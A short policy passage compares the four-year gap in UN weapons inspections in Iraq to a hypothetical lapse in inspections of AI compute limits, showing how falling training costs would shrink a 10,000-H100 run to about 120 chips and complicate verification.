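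UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002, when they could still look for the same kinds of weapons and factories. If inspectors of a compute limit were away for four years while the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold a year, a training run that had needed 10,000 H100s would need about 120 by their return. They would have to search far more buildings, and a model trained in their absence might already have been copied abroad.
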